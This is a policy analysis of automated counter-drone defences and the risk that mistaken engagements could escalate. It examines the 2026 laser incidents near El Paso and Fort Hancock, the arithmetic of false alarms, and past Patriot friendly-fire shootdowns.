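# Autonomous counter-drone interceptors in homeland defence: escalation risks and interagency rules of engagement

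## How a drone is detected, identified and stopped, and how a mistake could escalate

A counter-drone system is equipment that detects, tracks, identifies or stops drones. US official texts call it counter-UAS or C-UAS, where UAS stands for "unmanned aircraft system". The interceptor is the part that stops the drone, and it may be another drone, a missile, a gun, a laser, a microwave weapon or a jammer. Armed forces first bought this equipment for troops abroad, because their existing radars were suited to fast, high-flying jets and missed small, slow aircraft. Governments now install it at home as well. In the United States, the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) in August 2025 to coordinate the work. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of a full layered defence for one representative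 base at about $74 million. Army Times reported in *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026) that Poland and Romania have deployed Merops, a US-made drone that destroys other drones in flight.

In a country at peace, airliners, police helicopters, hobby drones, weather balloons and birds share the sky with the drones that defenders are looking for. Several agencies also have a say in what happens there. In the US, the military guards the airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates it, and some law enforcement agencies run their own counter-drone systems. A wrong engagement, meaning the use of force against an object that was not the intended kind of target, can kill people on the defender's own side and can draw in another government.

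### The time budget

A drone flying straight at a base at 100 km/h arrives about 72 seconds after the base's sensors detect it at 2 km. The defenders must do everything within that time, and most of it well before the end.

Speed moves the figure a good deal. The handbook that Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026) published in July gives 20 to 45 miles per hour for small drones and 70 to 140 for medium ones such as the Iranian Shahed-136, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. From 2 km out, the fastest small drone in that range needs 100 seconds and the fastest medium one 32. Detection range matters as much. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates, which assume a clear line of sight, convert into these warning times against the 100 km/h drone:

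| Sensor | Range | Time until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | about 6 miles (9.7 km) | 5 min 48 s |
| Radio-signal detector | about 2.5 miles (4 km) | 2 min 25 s |
| Ordinary camera, good light | about 2 miles (3.2 km) | 1 min 56 s |
| Infrared camera | about 1.3 miles (2.1 km) | 1 min 15 s |

Hills, woods and buildings shorten the six minutes of warning that radar gives, and a radar contact alone often doesn't show what the object is. Cameras could identify it, but their range is 2 miles at best, so visual identification starts with less than two minutes left.

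Suppose the defenders want a Merops to meet the drone at least 1 km from the base. If they detect the drone at 2 km, it reaches the 1 km mark in 36 seconds. The interceptor needs 13 seconds to fly out at its top speed of 280 km/h, ignoring the time it takes to launch and accelerate. That leaves 23 seconds to confirm the contact, identify it, get permission and launch. A crew comparing separate screens and phoning a superior will not finish in that time, and this is the clearest reason designers hand steps to software.

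### One engagement in order

Detection comes first, and software does nearly all of it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections; radio detectors automatically scan for the link between a drone and its operator; cameras increasingly run automatic target recognition; and microphones pick up motor noise. Each sensor has its own weakness. Radio detectors miss a drone that follows a stored route or is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, because it sends no radio signal. Engineers tune counter-drone radars to pick up very small reflections, so the radars also pick up birds.

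On 13 September 2026, Lithuanian authorities mistook a flock of birds near Vilnius for a possible drone. They announced a possible air threat at about 12:59 p.m. and ended the alert at 1:37, after NATO fighters had gone up to check. Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026) reported the national crisis centre's explanation that the signatures of birds and drones "can be similar" in early radar data. Xinhua's *Air alert in Vilnius lifted* (2026) added that Vilnius Airport suspended flights. Fighters took off over unclear objects again one weekend that autumn. kl.lt's *Gervės ar dronai?* ("Cranes or drones?") reported that an ornithologist was not surprised by the confusion. Nobody fired on 13 September, and the error did little harm because the Lithuanians could take 38 minutes to resolve it, whereas a base with only 72 seconds would not have time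 to send a pilot to look.

Next the system builds a track, its running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. The radar has to keep detecting the object to maintain the track, which is hard when a drone alternates between hovering and darting off. Tracking software can lose the object, merge two objects into one record, or transfer a label from one object to another when they pass close together. A transferred label is a serious error because every later step relies on it, and the operator's screen shows the wrong identity for an aircraft as if it were certain.

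Identification involves two judgements, what the object is and what its operator wants. For the first, software compares a contact's radar, radio or visual signature with a catalogue of known drones, and some systems use computer vision to combine several sensors. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study of US forces overseas, singles out identification as a step that AI could speed up. It also notes that clutter causes false alarms on fire-control radars and that fog, rain and cloud degrade cameras. The second judgement is much harder to automate. Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* observes that a threatening drone in busy airspace is often indistinguishable from a commercial or hobby one. In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. According to the JIATF-401 handbook's case study, the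 Air Force moved its F-22 fighters away before officials could establish what was flying, who was flying it, or why.

Then somebody decides whether to fire. The handbook confines AI to sorting, correlating and flagging sensor data and insists that it "does not counter drones. People do", in the words Inside Unmanned Systems quotes. It allows for wider machine latitude in combat than at home. As policy that is clear enough, but it leaves open how much judgement remains for the person. If software has filtered the contacts, assigned the identity, ranked the threats and proposed a weapon, an operator with 20 seconds left is mostly choosing whether to trust it. (US policy sorts weapons partly by whether a human or the machine selects the target.)

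Automation is already common in the intercept itself. Merops uses onboard sensors to home in at the end of its flight, locking on by radio signal, radar or heat, though its crew of four can also fly it by remote control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*. A homing interceptor can lock on to the wrong object, and the last few seconds leave little chance to correct it. One remedy is to let the operator abort the attack or switch targets in flight if someone reclassifies the target as friendly, as with an interceptor the US Army is testing in Europe (Andargachew, 2026, *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*). The Army values this partly because crews can launch earlier. Launching earlier also means launching on a weaker identification, so the gain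 in safety depends on someone continuing to check the target after launch.

The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether the target needs another. A jammed drone may return home, fly to a preset point or hover, and if it hovers it looks much like a drone that still works. Crews can waste a second shot on falling debris, or stand down too soon. Over the following hours or days, investigators use wreckage and recordings to work out what the object was and who sent it. Governments may have to make a statement or act before the investigation is finished.

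### Ways to stop a drone, and whom they endanger

| Means | What it does | Danger on the ground | Danger to aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out control or navigation signals | Drone may fall; other radio users lose signal | Can disturb satellite navigation |
| Takeover | Uses the drone's own link to command it | Low if the drone lands under control | Low |
| Drone interceptor | Rams the target or explodes near it | Debris from both, plus any payload | Severe if it homes on the wrong target |
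| Gun | Fires bullets or shells | Rounds that miss come down | Serious within its short range |
| Laser | Burns through the airframe | Can blind people; drone falls | Beam that misses can strike an aircraft |
| Microwave | Disables electronics | Can disable nearby equipment; drones fall | Electronics at risk within a few kilometres |

Missiles have the longest range, and the Congressional Budget Office rates their risk of collateral damage near people as high. It considers interceptor drones safer because they carry no explosive warhead, but the models now arriving do carry one. Merops has a two-kilogram fragmentation warhead, according to Army Times, and IonStrike's warhead has a fuse that detonates it close to the target.

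A laser beam has to stay on the drone for tens of seconds, the Congressional Budget Office estimates. That takes up a large part of a 72-second window and gives the operator time to drift off target. Energy that misses could blind a person or damage a satellite. The office describes US lasers as still in development, but JIATF-401's 2026 quick reference guide lists lasers among the counter-drone equipment already in the US inventory, Task & Purpose reported.

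Jamming and takeover have legal and technical limits, even over a city, where they look like the obvious choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* notes that jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and hacking into a drone's communications may each conflict with federal law. The technical limit is greater, because methods that attack a radio control link don't work on fibre-optic and self-navigating drones, which have none. False navigation signals may still push some of them off course. As such drones spread, defenders will more often have to use destructive methods, which the JIATF-401 handbook treats as a last resort.

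### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against what targets military forces may use force. On home soil, US forces usually follow a more restrictive set called the rules for the use of force. Hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, is important under both sets because forces that judge it to be present may be allowed to fire before an attack happens.

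Hostile intent is harder to judge with a drone than with a crewed aircraft. A fighter pilot can fly alongside an unfamiliar aeroplane, radio it and watch how the crew reacts. A small drone has no crew aboard to answer, and its operator may be miles away or absent. Defenders must therefore judge it mostly by its heading, height, speed and distance from something valuable. A lost delivery drone can match an attack drone on all of these measures, yet software that flags hostile intent has to rely on them, perhaps along with a list of known models.

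Air defenders also use standing orders about unidentified objects. C4ISRNET's *Army releases counter-drone training document* (2017) sets out three from a US Army manual. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement, and "weapons hold" to self-defence or a formal order. The Army has since issued a new edition of the manual, dated May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81*. Crews may fire at a clearly hostile drone under either "free" or "tight", but only "free" lets them fire at a balloon, a bird or a light aircraft with a dead transponder because they cannot identify it. Yet rules of engagement have been largely missing from discussion of the domestic counter-drone market, as Commercial UAV News complains.

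### From an error to a confrontation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study written for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. In the study's example, planners of NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target purely because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. The study adds that leaders often do not know how they will react to an act until it occurs.

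The Bosnian episode fits what strategists call inadvertent escalation, in which a confrontation grows because one side did not foresee how the other would interpret a deliberate act. Accidental escalation results from an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. Automation could contribute to both. A classifier that labels an airliner as a drone could cause accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation could follow when a system correctly destroys a foreign surveillance drone, within its rules and in half a minute, because doing so may cross a threshold no official had time to consider.

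An error in counter-drone defence could turn into a wider confrontation by at least five routes:

1. The defence hits a crewed or civil aircraft.
2. Force, or its effects, cross a border.
3. Officials read a harmless or stray object as an attack by another state.
4. The defence destroys a rival's drone and the rival retaliates.
5. The defence misses a real attack and the response overshoots.

Of the ways a mistake could escalate, hitting a civil aircraft has the clearest recent precedent. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet flying from Baku to Grozny crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Ukrainian drones were attacking Russia's North Caucasus at the time (Meduza, *Putin admits Russian air defenses downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight last year*, 2025). Vladimir Putin did not accept that Russian air defences were responsible until October 2025, according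 to Blackburn's *Putin admits Russian air defences downed Azerbaijan Airlines plane in 2024* (2025). He said the defenders were tracking three Ukrainian drones and fired two missiles, which exploded a few metres from the airliner.

It is unclear how far a machine was at fault. Putin blamed a "technical malfunction", according to Flying's *Russia Admits to Azerbaijan Flight Shootdown*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025) reports that the writer of a leaked note, said to be a Russian captain, took responsibility for passing on the final order to fire. If the note is genuine, people fired, perhaps on bad data. The case therefore shows how a defence aimed at drones can kill airline passengers, but it offers little evidence about what automation adds. Azerbaijan suspended flights to several Russian cities, closed Russian cultural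 centres and threatened to go to international courts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin admits for first time Russia shot down Azerbaijani passenger jet* (2025). It did not respond with force, but Azerbaijan and Russia had long been partners, and the risk of escalation would have been greater between two hostile governments.

The evidence for escalation across a border is weaker. The Congressional Budget Office warns that debris from a base near a city could land in crowded areas outside the base. Debris from a base near a border could likewise land in the neighbouring country. Merops has a range of 5 to 20 km, so a crew close to a border could send an interceptor across it while chasing a target. Jamming signals also cross borders. How seriously a neighbouring government took a crashed interceptor or an hour of lost satellite navigation would depend heavily on what else was happening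 at the time.

The Vilnius birds show how the third route begins, with a harmless object setting off a military response, and how an extra check can end it. Making sensors less sensitive or demanding more evidence before an alert would reduce false alarms, but it would also make a missed attack more likely. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe an attack on al-Asad Airbase in Iraq on 17 October 2023, in which US forces shot down one of two drones and the other, though damaged, got through and injured several Americans. After casualties like these, a government is under pressure to hit back hard, quite possibly before it knows who sent the drone.

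There is a strong case that shooting down a drone by mistake is unlikely to start a war. A drone has no crew to be killed or captured. The defender fires over its own territory, where its right to act is hard to dispute. The drone's owner can deny ownership or accept the loss, and both governments usually have more to lose from a war than from brief embarrassment. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), the opening of a Foreign Affairs essay, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders look for ways out. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States held off retaliating after Soviet troops shot down a crewed American spy plane. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three US soldiers without starting a war between Washington and Tehran. The two countries were in open combat by the end of February 2026, but the two-year gap makes it hard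 to attribute that fighting to the strike.

Those precedents make it hard to believe that a single downed drone would start a war between governments that wanted to avoid one. The rest of the argument applies fully only when the defender destroys a rival's drone inside its own airspace. An airliner carries people, and an interceptor that crashes in a neighbouring country is outside the defender's territory. When officials mistake birds for an attack, or fail to stop a real one, the danger lies in what they order next, possibly far from home. In these cases, the argument relies on leaders showing restraint in the hours or days after the shot, which depends on their learning quickly and correctly what their own equipment did.

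## The laser firings near El Paso and Fort Hancock, February 2026

In February 2026, people working for the US government twice fired a counter-drone laser at the wrong object near the Texas border with Mexico. The first time, they reportedly hit a party balloon. About two weeks later, soldiers destroyed a drone that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security's border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Nobody was hurt, but after the first shot the FAA closed the airport in El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, and members of the administration blamed an incursion from Mexico. Humans chose both targets, but the incidents are still relevant to automation because a machine in the same place would have had to work from the same information.

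The weapon was the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, a 20-kilowatt vehicle-mounted laser that C4ISRNET (2026) identifies as a version of AeroVironment's LOCUST system. The Pentagon wanted it on the border because smugglers frequently fly drones there. According to The Texas Tribune, a Homeland Security official told Congress in 2025 that the department had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in six months, or more than 4,500 a month. The Pentagon's figure of just over 1,000 incursions a month is far lower, presumably because many drones near the border never cross it.

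### El Paso, 9 to 11 February

The dispute over the laser began more than a year before it was first fired. Mark Ditlevson, a senior Pentagon official for homeland defence, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that the Pentagon and the FAA had exchanged technical data for over 14 months (*To Consider the Nominations of*, 2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved a request to let CBP use the weapon, although the FAA had not finished its safety review.

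Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said the FAA had warned of "a grave risk of fatalities or permanent injuries" to people flying through the area. He also said Ditlevson had personally told the FAA's chief counsel that the Pentagon meant to go ahead. In his reply, Ditlevson did not dispute this but argued that the law obliges the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA and "does not require approval".

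The two agencies had planned to meet about the laser later in February, but CBP personnel fired it first, on 9 February, near Fort Bliss, an Army base close to El Paso's airport. The Wikipedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures* summarises New York Times reporting on internal FAA emails. An FAA lawyer had warned Pentagon and CBP officials several times that the FAA would close the airspace unless the tests stopped. After the balloon incident, the Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

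The FAA carried out its threat and closed the airspace on the night of Tuesday 10 February. Airport staff learned of it when a local air traffic manager texted that headquarters had just stopped all flights until 21 February. At 10:47 p.m. local time, the airport's security manager passed on the order by email: from 11:30 p.m., nothing could fly within 10 nautical miles. "No other information given," he added. These messages come from public-records requests described in NOTUS's *'Mass Confusion'*. The closure extended up to 17,999 feet, and the FAA warned pilots that the government might use deadly force against an aircraft that posed an imminent threat.

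Nobody in El Paso knew why, and airport managers who considered asking the Pentagon decided it probably wouldn't tell them anything. The best explanation they got that night was a Homeland Security intelligence note, which reached them through someone at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. The note described efforts to counter drones from Mexico. It also included the FAA's assessment that such drones had flown only for smuggling or surveillance and that the FAA was tracking no armed ones.

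The FAA reopened the airspace at 7 a.m. on 11 February, seven and a half hours after closing it. The White House had intervened, according to *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026). An earlier Reuters report, *Pentagon shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* (Shepardson, 2026), described a deal in which the FAA would lift the restrictions if the Pentagon delayed further tests until a safety review.

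By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights, and crews had diverted medical evacuation flights to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The FAA had also closed about 2,000 square miles of airspace over southern New Mexico at the same time. It reopened that airspace on 13 February but would not say why it had closed it.

### What the laser hit

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced on 11 February that the Pentagon and the FAA had acted to stop a drone incursion by a Mexican cartel, and that "the threat has been neutralized". An unnamed administration official told reporters that several cartel drones had "breached US airspace" and that the Pentagon had disabled them. The official provided no evidence, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). According to another administration statement that day, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford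 had closed the airspace without consulting the Pentagon or Homeland Security, which fitted poorly with Duffy's account.

Officials who spoke anonymously gave a different account. One told NPR that CBP had fired at what it believed was a cartel drone, but that the object now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon (Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). An ABC News source and an official who spoke to Fox News also called it a balloon, though the latter said the military had shot it down. Most reports attribute the firing to CBP. Reed told the Senate hearing that CBP had acted under the Pentagon's supervision, which may have caused the confusion.

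Reports conflict on whether the laser hit anything. In *Our heads are exploding*, Funk and Toropin (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that "nothing was hit", but a congressional aide told Shepardson that CBP had reportedly taken down four suspected cartel drones. Explanations for the closure also differed. On the first day, Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) attributed it to the Pentagon's plans to test the laser. An industry official briefed by the FAA told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the problem was the Pentagon's own drones flying outside normal paths from a base near the airport.

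The balloon account is the best supported of these versions. Several news organisations heard it from officials, and it would be an embarrassing thing for a government source to make up. "Nothing was hit" could mean that the beam missed or that there was no drone to hit. The aide's four drones were only "suspected", and if CBP did fire four times, the balloon may have been one of the four suspected drones.

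The administration's version looks weaker after senators received a classified briefing on 4 March. A week later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that officials had used the laser "on multiple occasions" and that it did not appear to have stopped any specific drone threat. She also wrote that the leaders of all three agencies had acknowledged serious failures. Her letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) is partly partisan, but she had heard the classified account.

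On 11 February the US government blamed the closure on an incursion from Mexico, while a US official told ABC News that the object was a balloon. Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico's president, said she had "no information about the use of drones on the border" and that US authorities should contact her government if they had more. Mexico's defence and navy secretaries were due to meet officials of US Northern Command (Northcom), which is responsible for defending North America, in Washington that same day. Sheinbaum said they would "listen", and that her government would look into the exact causes of the closure.

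Mexico politely asked for more information, a mild response that was easy in the circumstances. The Americans had accused criminals rather than the Mexican state, nobody had died, the closure did not extend into Mexico, and the two militaries had already arranged a meeting. A government whose own armed forces had just been accused, with no meeting planned, would have found it harder to respond this way. The error also lasted longer in public than in private, and a president deciding how to respond to an incursion might have been relying on Duffy's version.

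### Fort Hancock, 25 or 26 February

Fort Hancock is a small town about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. CBP launched a drone nearby without telling the military task force assigned to the border. Soldiers saw an unfamiliar drone in military airspace, judged it a threat and shot it down with the laser. A preliminary internal Pentagon report concluded that the military had treated the drone as unknown because of this lack of notice, according to FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*, which cites the report. The New York Times first described it.

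Reports give different dates for the shot, and the hour remains unclear. The Associated Press and the New York Times dated it to Thursday 26 February. Reuters later dated it to the 25th, and the news article *Whoops* cites a Bloomberg report that the FAA learned of it on Wednesday, after it had happened. On Thursday the FAA widened an existing flight restriction around the town and set it to last until 24 June. Commercial flights were unaffected, and air ambulances could still enter with permission from the military's border task force.

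The date matters a little because of a Senate committee hearing that opened at 9:34 a.m. that Thursday. Ditlevson said there that El Paso "was not a failure" and that he was confident there would be no problem in future. If the Wednesday date is right, soldiers had already shot down the CBP drone when he said this.

Late that evening the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP issued a joint statement about a "seemingly threatening" drone. They stressed that the shot was fired far from populated areas and commercial flights, and promised to cooperate better.

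### Which failures automation would fix

At El Paso, someone misidentified the object. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers correctly identified a drone but were wrong about its owner and purpose. The two errors require different remedies, though senators tended to attribute both incidents to poor coordination.

The dispute with the FAA was partly over who could approve use of the laser, so "coordination" is also a slightly misleading word for it. The FAA knew a good deal about the laser. Representative Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico Democrat, said the agency had been following the tests for days, and he called the closure a "disproportionate response", KVIA reported. The FAA said it lacked the data to complete a risk assessment. It also had no agreed power to stop the firing, so it closed the airspace instead. In the last week of February, about two weeks after the closure, the Pentagon and CBP told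 congressional aides that they believed they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. Better data sharing would not settle that disagreement. At Fort Hancock, by contrast, one message from CBP would probably have saved the drone.

Automation could help most to prevent mistakes like labelling the balloon a drone. A balloon drifts with the wind and has no motor to hear or radio link to detect, and software could instantly compare its track with wind data. It is unclear whether a person or a program first labelled this balloon a drone. A careful crew could also have made the comparison, since the balloon was drifting and they probably had much longer than the 72 seconds that a fast drone allows.

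Automation would not have prevented the Fort Hancock error. Software recognises a friendly drone from a flight plan, a list or an identifying signal, all of which the drone's owner must supply. CBP supplied nothing to the military, so an automated system would have been no more able than the soldiers to identify the drone. It would also have fired sooner. Any delay while a crew hesitates gives somebody a chance to telephone CBP, and designers of faster systems are trying to remove that delay. Requiring the system to query CBP's flight controllers before every shot would work, but this depends on an agreement to share data, which the agencies could make just as well for human crews.

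An automatic alert to the FAA at lock-on would be more reliable than one sent by a busy crew, and would help air traffic controllers keep aircraft clear. It would not have prevented the El Paso closure, because the Pentagon had already heard the FAA's objection and gone ahead.

### Why most alarms can be false

Better software runs into a problem of arithmetic wherever real threats are rare. Suppose a system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It correctly flags 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

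| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

Only about 9.5 of some 29 alarms are real, so a crew that fired at every alarm would hit the wrong thing about two times out of three. Yet the system has classified 98% of all tracks correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure.

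The general rule is short. If *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile tracks the system flags, and *f* the share of harmless tracks it flags by mistake, then the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising *s* hardly helps. Even if the system caught all 10 hostile tracks, only 34% of its alarms would be real. Cutting *f* helps much more. At 0.1% instead of 2%, about 90% of alarms are real. The share of real alarms depends most on *p*, which engineers can't control. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile, less than 5% of the original system's alarms are real.

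How often an alarm near El Paso is right depends on whether it is meant to detect drones or attacks. Drones are common there, so a drone alarm could be right quite often. If the FAA was correct that it was tracking no armed drones, an attack alarm would have been wrong almost every time.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the crew point a camera at each of the 29 flagged objects, and the camera has the same error rates as the first sensor but its errors are independent of the first sensor's. About 9 hostile tracks and 0.4 harmless ones would still be flagged, so 96% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the defenders would miss about one hostile track in ten instead of one in twenty, and they would need time for the second look. The calculation also fails if the same objects fool both sensors, as a shiny balloon at a distance might.

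### Congress, the test and the April agreement

Senior Democrats on three House committees asked for a joint classified briefing on 18 February, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. After the Fort Hancock firing, Rick Larsen and two other House Democrats said their "heads are exploding". They blamed the White House for sidestepping a bipartisan proposal to train counter-drone operators and improve communication between the agencies.

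Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was also critical. He said after the 4 March briefing that coordination "fell far below what should have happened", according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had partly conceded this in February, when she said in PBS NewsHour's *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026) that the agencies were still working on communication.

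In her letter of 11 March, Cantwell called the El Paso firing part of the first known domestic use of a counter-drone laser outside controlled environments, and wrote that the lack of coordination had probably broken the law. Two days later Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate jointly. Her letter quotes Bedford telling a closed briefing that El Paso "was not well coordinated", which directly contradicts Ditlevson's testimony. Lopez (2026) reported in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* that a House committee adopted two amendments by Vasquez to the annual defence bill in June. They would require the Pentagon to explain the closure and report on its coordination with the other agencies.

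The agencies responded by testing the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March, which the military said was to "specifically address FAA safety concerns" (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). Testers fired at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 from the laser's maximum effective range for up to eight seconds. A JIATF-401 spokesperson said this caused no structural damage.

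The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether the laser would shut itself off when it picked up ADS-B, the signal aircraft use to broadcast their position. It did. It also stopped unexpectedly once while tracking a practice target without firing, and the testers then found that an airliner approaching Albuquerque, many miles away, had come within about one degree of the laser's line of aim. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, described the episode in DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) and called it a "tipping point" for the evaluation.

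In this case automation restrains the operator. When the operator presses "fire", software checks that the beam points away from protected zones, that the laser has locked on to something and that its subsystems are working, and blocks the shot if any check fails. This is a sensible way to protect airliners, but it can't do much for an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position over ADS-B. These signals are also easy to fake, so an attacker might try to shield a drone with a false one.

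McLellan said the laser also held fire in scenarios involving friendly and unknown aircraft, which is encouraging. But the checks AeroVironment has listed concern where the beam is going and whether the system is working properly. None of them establishes that the target is a drone or who owns it, so the laser could pass every check while aimed at a party balloon.

An undamaged fuselage also does not show whether the beam could dazzle the pilots. The agencies did not release the test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers checked for this.

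On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that it and the Pentagon had completed a safety assessment and signed an agreement. In a marked change from its position two months earlier, the FAA found that, with "proper safety controls" in place, the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon would keep coordinating with the FAA so that the laser did not affect civilian aircraft, pilots, navigation equipment or air traffic services. The two agencies also agreed to use the same assessment method from the start for other systems intended for use in the United States.

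According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which should make emergency closures less necessary. Those conditions are hard to establish. JIATF-401 declined to provide the agreement's text, and the FAA did not immediately respond to a request for it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

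If it works as described, the agreement addresses the dispute that closed El Paso's airport, but it does much less to prevent mistaken shots like these two. The assessment covered the danger to passing aircraft, and a crew can misidentify a balloon even where the airspace is safe. By most accounts CBP fired the first shot, and it flew the drone that soldiers destroyed with the second, but it was not among the announced signatories, which were the FAA and the Pentagon. C4ISRNET noted that the agreement does not appear to settle who has the final say on firing when the military, CBP and the FAA all have jurisdiction.

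## Automated air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft, 1988 to 2024

The people who fired the laser in Texas chose the targets themselves. Larger air defences give better evidence of what happens when software does much of the target selection, because armed forces began automating them decades ago to stop missiles that arrive too fast for an unaided crew. The best-documented errors involve Patriot, a US Army system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

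### Patriot's automatic mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, software tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise any launch. US policy calls this a semi-autonomous weapon because it engages only targets a human operator has selected. In automatic mode, Patriot selects and fires at targets itself unless the supervising operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

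In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else flies. Patriot covers lower, much busier airspace. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who started working on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, considered its firing logic too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

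The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automation. Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that are too complicated and too quick to intercept for a person to direct each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came home confident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 advising caution, which the Army ignored. He is therefore not a neutral witness, but a Pentagon advisory committee later came to much the same view.

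### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The crew queried the target for a friendly reply, got none and fired. The Patriot missile hit the jet at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

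The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a friend-or-foe identification reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that the Tornado met them as it came in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

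The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have automatically answered the battery's radio query and identified the jet as friendly. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted version of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. A complete power failure would presumably have disabled the jet's Mode 1 replies too, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

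The crew believed what their equipment showed them and had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide. Hawley's history suggests that Patriot units generally ran in automatic mode at the time.

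If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not taught them how to spot a false alarm.

The crew also followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. Five of the eight contributory factors on the British list concern Patriot and how the US Army operated it. One of the five is the rules of engagement, which did little to make sure that the object was an anti-radiation missile.

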